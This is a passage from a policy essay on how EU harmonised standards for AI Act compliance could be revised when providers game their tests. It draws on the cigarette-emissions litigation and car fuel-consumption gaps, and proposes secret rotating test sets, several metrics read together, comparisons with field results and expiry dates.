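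The industry also helped to write the test. Bialous and Yach, in *Whose standard is it, anyway?*, studied internal tobacco company documents that became public through US court settlements. They write in their subtitle that the industry "determines" the ISO standards for tobacco. Much of the scientific groundwork came from CORESTA, a research association whose members include the big cigarette companies. The ISO committee's choice of puff and its decision to leave the filter's ventilation holes open determined whether most cigarettes met the legal limit. Engineers from the AI industry also sit on JTC 21, the committee drafting standards for the AI Act.

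### Eight years in court

In 2018 the foundation and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch food safety authority to take non-compliant cigarettes off the market. The authority refused because the cigarettes passed the prescribed test. The dispute went to the district court in Rotterdam, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the directive's reference to the ISO methods was valid.

The Court upheld it in February 2022, in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd*, case C-160/20. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the press release on the judgment, sets out the main points:

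- The limits apply to emissions as measured by the ISO methods, and the directive allows no other method.
- The tobacco industry's participation in the ISO work does not in itself make the reference invalid.
- Studies published after the directive's adoption on 3 April 2014 cannot be used to judge its validity.
- The methods bind manufacturers, who can obtain the standards, but they do not bind the general public, because the Official Journal never published them.

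The rule on later studies makes it hard to correct a flawed test through the courts, because evidence that a test has failed nearly always comes after lawmakers have adopted it. If judges must ignore that evidence when they assess validity, only the legislator or the Commission can act on it.

The last point still helped the foundation, because the Court added that if the ISO methods did not bind the foundation, the national court should look for a method that suits cigarettes "consumed as intended" and protects health well. In November 2022 the Rotterdam court found the ISO method inadequate because it did not account for the blocked holes. The court said the Commission would have to supply a better one, according to DutchNews.nl (2022).

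The Dutch authorities appealed, as did Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and other companies. The appeal court sent new questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in April 2026 that because the foundation had seen the ISO standards, it could not use a different method to have cigarettes withdrawn (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). However, the Court insisted that the public must have free access to such standards, which CEN and CENELEC (2026) read as leaving their copyright untouched.

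The case has gone back to the Dutch appeal court, and the test the foundation challenged in 2018 still applies. The Commission has the power to adapt the methods to scientific progress, and a revision of the whole directive is coming, as the National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) notes, but neither has yet produced a new test.

### Detection, power and resistance

Drivers could use fuel receipts and an odometer to discover that their cars used more fuel than the official figure, and a website could compile thousands of these findings into evidence. Smokers cannot measure the tar in a puff because that requires a laboratory. In the Netherlands, a public institute that had a reason to investigate did the measuring.

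Missed cancers come to light more often than wrongly rejected applicants do, so in this respect a melanoma detector is more like a car and hiring software is more like cigarettes. Providers of either product could build in a check like a car's fuel monitor by logging each decision and comparing it with the outcome, including for a sample of rejected applicants.

In both cases, the people who found the gap could not change the test, but the Commission could, with the approval of others. It acted sooner on cars, where the law gave it regular data and required it to compare them with the official figures. For cigarettes, it has the power to act, but no similar routine makes it reconsider the test every year. Still, the plug-in hybrids show that having data and a duty to compare them is not enough when the correction is expensive for a large industry.

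Companies resisted in both cases, partly out of self-interest, but they also had a fair argument. They had designed their products to meet a published rule, and a stricter test can make an unchanged product illegal. Car manufacturers disputed the data and later asked for a delay. Tobacco companies defended the existing method in court, as did a Dutch authority that apparently considered the method inadequate but thought the law gave it no choice.

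### Where the comparison with AI fails

Cars and cigarettes had numerical limits, set in law or derived from it, and every manufacturer reported the same quantity. The public AI drafts mostly let the provider choose both the metric and the limit, which gives companies less of a common target. But the ICCT could calculate an average gap of 37% only because every car had an official figure in grams per kilometre. If one provider reports recall, another precision and a third AUC, nobody can calculate an average gap for hiring software, and a gradual drift like the one between 2001 and 2016 could go unnoticed.

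Test results for AI are also harder to compare with results in use than car emissions are. A gram of CO2 is the same in a laboratory and on a motorway, so once someone has measured emissions in both places, any remaining argument is about how people drive. The meaning of "suitable applicant" can vary between employers. If a program's recall is 80% in the provider's test and 60% at an employer, the program may be worse than claimed, or the employer's recruiters may have a different idea of who is suitable. AI providers could therefore dispute a gap for much longer than car manufacturers did.

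AI testing has some advantages over these earlier cases. Repeating a test on a new set of CVs is cheaper than building a new emissions laboratory, although someone still has to label the CVs. The AI Act also lets an authority rebut the presumption of conformity with a different test from the one in the standard, whereas the Dutch foundation lost because the tobacco directive allowed no other measurement.

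## How a standard can be revised when gaming appears

If providers learn to pass a standard's test without improving their systems, someone has to correct the test or end the standard's legal effect. CEN and CENELEC can correct the test by rewriting the standard, but the decision to remove its presumption of conformity belongs to the Commission, which cannot rewrite the standard itself.

### The available procedures

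| Procedure | Who can start it | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment or full revision | JTC 21, often at the suggestion of a national body or the Commission | Normally 12 weeks for the Enquiry and 8 for the Formal Vote, none for drafting | A corrected text, which needs a new citation |
| Periodic review | CEN and CENELEC, automatically | At least every five years | National bodies confirm, change or withdraw the standard |
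| New or amended standardisation request | The Commission, with the backing of national representatives | One month for CEN and CENELEC to reply; the request sets the delivery date | An order for new work |
| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | None | The Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation |
| Common specifications | The Commission | None | Technical rules from the Commission that give the same presumption |

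An amendment changes some clauses of a standard, and a full revision replaces the whole document. Replacing a fixed blur filter with one that an assessor picks at random would probably take an amendment. Moving from one bias measure to four might affect so many clauses that JTC 21 would prefer a revision. Either way, the new text goes through an Enquiry and a vote like a new standard. CEN and CENELEC can fix misprints faster through a corrigendum, but they can't use one to change a test that providers have learned to game.

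The periodic review covers even standards that nobody has complained about. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, in July 2026, so its review is due by mid-2031. That is a long time in AI, but JTC 21 can start an amendment at any point.

A corrected text restores the presumption of conformity only if it counts as a harmonised standard, which requires a Commission request. The current request, M/613, expires in February 2027. JTC 21 could still work on a flaw found after that date, but the Commission may first have to extend the request or issue a new one.

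The formal objection is the main way to challenge a standard that the Commission has already cited. Under Article 11 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can send the Commission a detailed explanation of why it thinks the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission consults experts and national representatives, then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it to part of the standard or withdraw it. If necessary, it also asks CEN and CENELEC to revise the text. Companies, charities and rejected job applicants cannot file an objection themselves, so they have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one.

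In January 2015, the Commission cited EN 474-1, a standard for earth-moving machinery such as excavators, with a restriction. The standard relied on an international test of how much the driver can see, and the Commission decided that passing this test gave no presumption of conformity on visibility. The rest of the standard had its normal legal effect. The Commission could restrict a gamed robustness test in the same way, leaving the legal effect of the other clauses unchanged.

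Article 41 of the AI Act allows common specifications only as a substitute for missing standards, even though the Commission drafts them itself and might produce them more quickly than a revised standard. The Commission may adopt them only if CEN and CENELEC refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that do not comply with the request or insufficiently address fundamental rights. It also cannot adopt them if a cited standard already covers the same requirement, or if one is expected within a reasonable period.

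The Commission therefore cannot adopt common specifications while a gamed standard remains cited. It would first have to withdraw the reference, and Article 11 provides for that only after an objection. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), did not amend Article 41.

### Systems already on the market

Withdrawing a citation does not take any product off the market. The presumption of conformity normally ends only for systems sold after the withdrawal, and the Commission often sets the withdrawal date some months ahead so that companies can adapt. Providers can also keep selling a system if they show in another way that it complies.

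A new standard does not by itself require a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43, a provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. A CV-ranking program that passed a flawed bias test in 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2030 with its original declaration of conformity. An authority could ask why the provider had ignored a widely known flaw, but the authority would have to raise the matter itself.

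Withdrawal has larger consequences where cited standards determine who assesses a product. A maker of face recognition software may assess its own product only if it fully applies cited standards. The revised Article 43(3) has a similar rule for manufacturers of Annex I products whose product law lets them avoid a notified body by applying standards. If the Commission withdrew the accuracy standard, new products from both groups would need an outside assessment until a replacement arrived. Notified bodies could face a sudden backlog, which gives the Commission a practical reason to hesitate.

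A flaw can also spread to other standards. The European Parliament and Council want future standards for AI in regulated products to build on the ones cited under the AI Act, so a weak bias test might appear in several product standards, each with its own revision procedure. Until the machinery law has its own AI standards, those cited under the AI Act also give a presumption of conformity with the machinery law. If the Commission withdrew one, makers of AI-controlled machinery would also lose that presumption for the requirements it covered.

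### The proposed reform of Regulation 1025/2012

The rules above still apply, but the Commission wants to replace them. It announced the reform on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) says the reform would repeal that regulation, and lists limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, among the current system's weaknesses. The Commission's June 2025 evaluation had already pointed to the system's slow pace, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

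EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main changes. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clarify when it may fall back on common specifications. It could also make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system and let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work. "Interim deliverables" could support conformity while a full standard is being developed.

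Of the changes that EUbusiness lists, interim deliverables could help most against gaming. If JTC 21 could issue a corrected test as an interim document, providers could switch to it long before the amended standard was ready. The other changes mainly aim to get new standards out sooner, and none sets a deadline for deciding on formal objections.

The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. On 3 December 2026, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) called for stronger representation of small firms in it. The rules for market surveillance may also change, as the Commission is revising them in parallel, according to CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act*. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is a separate bill that covers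 common specifications in seven other regulations, including those on machinery and batteries, but its title does not mention the AI Act.

### How gaming would come to light

A gamed system performs worse in use than its test result indicated. The provider is best placed to notice, because Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider describes how it will do this in a monitoring plan. Employers that use the CV-ranking program may supply some of the data.

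The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for post-market monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility makes results harder to compare. If one provider tracks recall every month and another counts complaints, nobody can combine their figures to see whether systems across the market perform worse in use than in tests. Providers also monitor their own systems, although they have the most to lose from a bad result, and Article 72 does not require them to publish what they find.

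Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These incidents include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

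Incident reports are better at revealing accidents than gaming. Suppose a melanoma detector has a declared recall of 90% and a true recall of 75%. Among 200 users with melanoma, it will miss about 50 instead of 20, but each missed case looks like an error the provider had already declared, so only the total reveals the problem. The Act also leaves most medical device incidents to the reporting system in the medical device rules, so the AI authority may not receive these reports. A discriminatory rejection by hiring software could qualify as a serious incident, but only if someone discovers that the software caused it.

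The reports may also go to different bodies. If one company or group makes both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, the provider usually reports to the Commission's AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority. A startup that builds a hiring program on another firm's model reports directly to a national authority. A pattern across ten products could therefore first appear as ten separate reports spread across several countries.

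Market surveillance authorities can also discover gaming by testing systems themselves. The European Parliament and Council clarified how bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documentation through these authorities. An equality body that handles complaints against several employers might be the first to notice that their software passed the same test but disadvantages the same group.

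Outside researchers can also use a public EU database, where providers of most Annex III systems must upload their instructions for use, including the declared accuracy. Suppose a standard set a pass mark of 80%, and hundreds of systems declared 80% or 81% but hardly any declared 79%. That pattern would suggest tuning or selective reporting, as a cluster just above 0.8 would have in New York.

### From an authority back to JTC 21

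No rule requires anyone to send monitoring data or incident reports to JTC 21, but the Act provides a less direct way to report flaws in a standard. When an authority restricts or withdraws a non-compliant system and notifies the other member states, Article 79 requires it to indicate whether a shortcoming in a harmonised standard caused the non-compliance. Other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object to the measure.

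If someone objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether the authority was right. If it was, and the standard was at fault, Article 81 obliges the Commission to apply the objection procedure in Article 11, which can lead it to ask CEN and CENELEC for a revision. If nobody objects, the authority's measure stands, and the Act does not expressly require the Commission to do anything about the standard. An obvious flaw that all the authorities agree on may therefore be less likely to be sent back to JTC 21 than a disputed one.

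Informal routes may work better. Commission officials observe JTC 21's meetings, and any national standards body can propose an amendment. Engineers from AI companies also sit on the committee and may know how a test can be gamed, but a company that benefits from the flaw has little reason to let its engineers mention it. The committee's agendas are not public, so a researcher who reports a flaw may never learn whether the committee discussed it.

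### A timeline for a flaw found the next day

Suppose the bias standard moves at about the pace of EN 18286 and the Commission cites it on 1 October 2027. The next day, a researcher shows that providers can pass the standard's test by adding randomly chosen applicants to the shortlist.

| Date | Step | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2027 | The researcher publishes the flaw | | Assumption |
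| January 2028 | JTC 21 agrees to prepare an amendment | 3 months | Estimate |
| September 2028 | The draft is ready and the Enquiry opens | 8 months | Estimate |
| Late November 2028 | The Enquiry closes | 12 weeks | Rule |
| Late February 2029 | JTC 21 has dealt with the comments | 3 months | Estimate |
| Late April 2029 | The Formal Vote ends | 8 weeks | Rule |
| June 2029 | CEN and CENELEC publish the amended standard | 6 weeks | Estimate |
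| September 2029 | The Commission cites it | 3 months, as for EN 18286 | Estimate |
| September 2030 | The old version loses its effect | 12 months | Estimate; the Commission chooses the date |

Citing a corrected test would take about 23 months, and the rules fix only 20 weeks of that. The drafting estimate is probably optimistic, because JTC 21 took 29 months to get EN 18286 from the first request to Enquiry, although amending one test is a much smaller job. Skipping the Formal Vote would save two months. The duties for hiring software begin on 2 December 2027, so providers could rely on the flawed test for most of the first three years.

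A restriction could come sooner, because nobody has to write a better test first. If a government took three months to prepare an objection and the Commission took nine to consult, decide and publish, the flawed clause would lose its effect in October 2028. Both durations are guesses, since Article 11 sets no deadline.

The route through market surveillance would take longer. Suppose an authority finishes its first investigation in December 2028, a year after the duties begin, and another member state objects to the resulting measure. The Commission could then take until June 2029 to decide that the standard was at fault, and the objection procedure would start only after that.

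### A repository that changes faster than the standard

These delays are a good reason to keep the parts of a test that quickly become outdated out of the standard. They could go into the "dynamic repository" of test methods that Tamponi and colleagues want the standards bodies to maintain. Each entry would explain which risk a method addresses and where it fails. Providers could add their experience and suggest new methods, and JTC 21 would use these contributions to learn which parts of the standard need updating.

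For the melanoma detector, the standard might require tests against the disturbances that matter in clinics. If a clinic found that a new camera distorted skin colours, the repository's editors could add a test for this within weeks, and providers could start using it while JTC 21 was still discussing an amendment. Bisconti and Galisai similarly suggest that standards require "stressor libraries" (collections of simulated threats) and periodic updates to them.

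The best evidence for a repository that regularly adds new kinds of image damage comes from Mintun and colleagues. Their two training methods looked equally good until they tried new kinds of damage, and such a repository would expose differences like this. Tamponi and colleagues also warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

Nobody has yet run such a repository for a law like the AI Act. The closest precedent that Tamponi and colleagues discuss is the OECD's catalogue of AI tools and metrics, which they say is out of date. A repository needs paid editors to remove old methods as well as add new ones. The editors would also have to be wary of companies that propose tests their own products already pass.

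New methods also require repeated testing, which Bisconti and Galisai warn can become prohibitively expensive. They want standards to specify what a provider can monitor continuously, what it must test at intervals and which changes call for a full reassessment. The provider should set the rule for full reassessments in advance. For the CV-ranking program, changing the layout of the results page would not require a new test, but replacing the underlying language model would.

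### Undisclosed and rotating test data

A public test method can still use secret test cases. For example, an independent laboratory could hold a collection of skin photographs with known diagnoses, run each manufacturer's detector on them and report the results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long tested face recognition software in a similar way, running software submitted by developers on photographs the developers do not see.

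Limiting the number of attempts is at least as important as keeping the test cases secret, because secrecy alone does not prevent selection by luck. The provider with 100 equally good melanoma detectors had a five-in-six chance that at least one would pass by luck, and secret cases would not change this if the laboratory tested all 100. If the laboratory accepted only three attempts, the chance would drop to about 5%.

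Secret cases also leak over time, through careless staff or repeated submissions. To detect leaks, the laboratory can replace part of the collection every year and compare detectors' scores on the old and new photographs. Suppose most detectors score 90% on the old photographs and 89% on the new ones, which suggests the new ones are slightly harder. If one detector scores 94% and 88% on sets of 1,000 photographs each, its drop is five points larger than normal. That difference is too large to put down to chance, so the detector may have been trained on the old photographs.

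Rotating the test set makes the result depend partly on which cases are drawn. A detector with a true recall of 92% has roughly a one-in-eight chance of falling below a 90% pass mark on a random set of 200 melanomas. The laboratory could reduce that chance by using more cases, but each new set needs fresh diagnoses. Melanomas are so rare that in practice the laboratory would have to collect them from specialist clinics and correct the precision figures for the higher share of melanomas there.

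The bigger obstacle to secret tests is legal, since the Act doesn't require an outside assessor for most Annex III systems before sale. Secret tests would suit notified bodies, and market surveillance authorities could use them for spot checks on hiring software. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate testing facilities to support these authorities, and those facilities could hold the test data.

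If no independent body can hold the test data, a standard could require the provider to test on applications received after it finished developing the program, since it cannot have trained on them. The provider would have to name the test period in advance, because otherwise it could discard a bad result and test again on another month's applications.

### Several metrics read together

Gaming several metrics at once is harder than gaming one. In the hiring example, adding random applicants to the shortlist improved the impact ratio but worsened other measures, so reporting all of them would expose the trick.

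This design adds little work, since the provider already has the confusion matrix for each group. It works less well if every metric has its own pass mark. A good system with a 5% chance of failing each of four independent tests through bad luck has a 19% chance of failing at least one. Few real systems could pass on every bias measure anyway, so it makes more sense to require providers to disclose the full set, but someone then has to read the figures critically.

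Bisconti and Galisai recommend families of tests for systems such as language models, because a single score captures little of the behaviour that depends on the instructions and tools a model receives. They also want providers to supply a software environment where others can easily rerun the tests. An assessor could then calculate a metric the provider had left out without rebuilding the test from a written description.

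### Comparing test results with results in use

The most direct check on gaming is to measure the same quantity before sale and in use:

gap = test result − result in use

A small, stable gap between test scores and performance in real use is normal, but a gap that grows across the market while test scores rise suggests that developers are tuning their systems to the test. Drivers' fuel records showed such a gap for cars, but fuel consumption is easier to measure than the suitability of job applicants.

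For the CV-ranking program, someone has to find out how many suitable applicants it rejected. If its declared recall is 80% and its recall in use is 70%, the provider needs about 110 suitable applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If one applicant in ten is suitable, experienced recruiters would have to review about 1,100 applicants, chosen regardless of the program's decisions. Few employers would do this alone, but 50 of the provider's customers could each review 22.

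A standard could require this pooled check as part of the monitoring plan. Employers would have to agree on what makes an applicant suitable, because otherwise a gap might only reflect that some recruiters are stricter than others. They would also have to spend time on people the program had rejected, for the benefit of a software company and future applicants.

Some of the comparison can happen before sale. The Act already allowed Annex III systems to be tested in real-world conditions, and the European Parliament and Council extended this to most AI products covered by Annex I. Member states must also have at least one "regulatory sandbox", a supervised environment for trying out new systems, running by 2 August 2027. Tamponi and colleagues consider sandboxes a valuable complement to benchmarks, which can miss changes in data or setting, but add that organisers find it hard to design a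 sandbox that meets every participant's needs.

### Expiry dates

Under the present rules, a flawed test keeps its legal effect until someone acts. The Commission could instead cite a test for a fixed period, say three years, after which the presumption of conformity would lapse unless JTC 21 showed that the test still distinguished good systems from bad ones. Evidence could include the gap between test and field results, or results on a fresh set of test cases.

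The Act already limits how long some assessments remain valid. A notified body's certificate is valid for at most five years for Annex I products and four for Annex III systems, and the body must reassess the system before extending the certificate. New York's law limits each bias audit to one year. These limits require companies to repeat a test, but they do not require anyone to check whether the test still works.

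The main risk of expiry dates is that a test expires before its replacement is ready. If a test expired after two years and an amendment took 23 months, JTC 21 would have to start replacing the test almost as soon as the Commission cited it. Legislators would also be tempted to extend the date, as the Commission now proposes to delay the correction for plug-in hybrids. It would be safer to put expiry dates only on the parts that become outdated quickly, such as lists of disturbances, and leave the rest of the standard in force.

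### Objections to tests that change

Providers can fairly object that they need to know a test before they design a product to pass it. A startup that spends a year on a melanoma detector should not find out afterwards that the laboratory measures something else. This is a strong argument against keeping the metric or pass mark secret, but a weak one against keeping the test cases secret. Learner drivers know the rules and the standard they must reach, but not which streets the examiner will choose. A standard could likewise publish the metric, the pass mark and the kinds of patients and cameras in the collection, and provide some practice cases.

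Secret tests are also hard to reconcile with public access to the law. The Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and insists on access to them, and the proposed reform would create free repositories of these texts, according to EUbusiness. The choice of test photographs can affect who passes as much as the pass mark does, for example if half of them show unusually difficult moles. This weakens the argument that the photographs can stay secret because they are evidence, not legal rules. The laboratory should therefore publish how it selects cases, release retired cases, and let a provider that fails request a second test on different ones. Releasing medical photographs may also require the patients' consent.

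Frequent changes would burden small firms most. A large company can assign someone to follow every update, while a startup already struggles with the cost of compliance. Changing the test data is much less disruptive than changing the text of the standard, because the provider can keep its procedures and only has to rerun the test. JTC 21 could also release all but urgent fixes together on a fixed date each year. But a gamed test also hurts small firms, because an honest startup with one good model is at a disadvantage if a large competitor can afford to train 5,000 variants and submit the one that scores best by luck.

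The hardest objection is that the repository could bypass the Commission's check before citation. If a cited standard required providers to use whatever methods were currently in the repository, the repository's editors could change the effect of the law without review by the Commission, the national bodies or the public. M/613 already forbids standards from claiming to cover a legal requirement merely by referring to another standard, and referring to a web page that changes every month would be worse.

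Tamponi and colleagues avoid this by making new methods purely informative until an official update. But a provider could then ignore the new test for distorted colours and keep its presumption of conformity. As a compromise, the standard could require providers to consult the repository and give reasons if they leave out a relevant test. The Commission would have checked that duty when it cited the standard, and the repository's editors could not create a new pass mark. The editors would still gain some influence, since an assessor would probably be suspicious of a skipped test, so they should have to disclose their employers and publish their reasons for each change.
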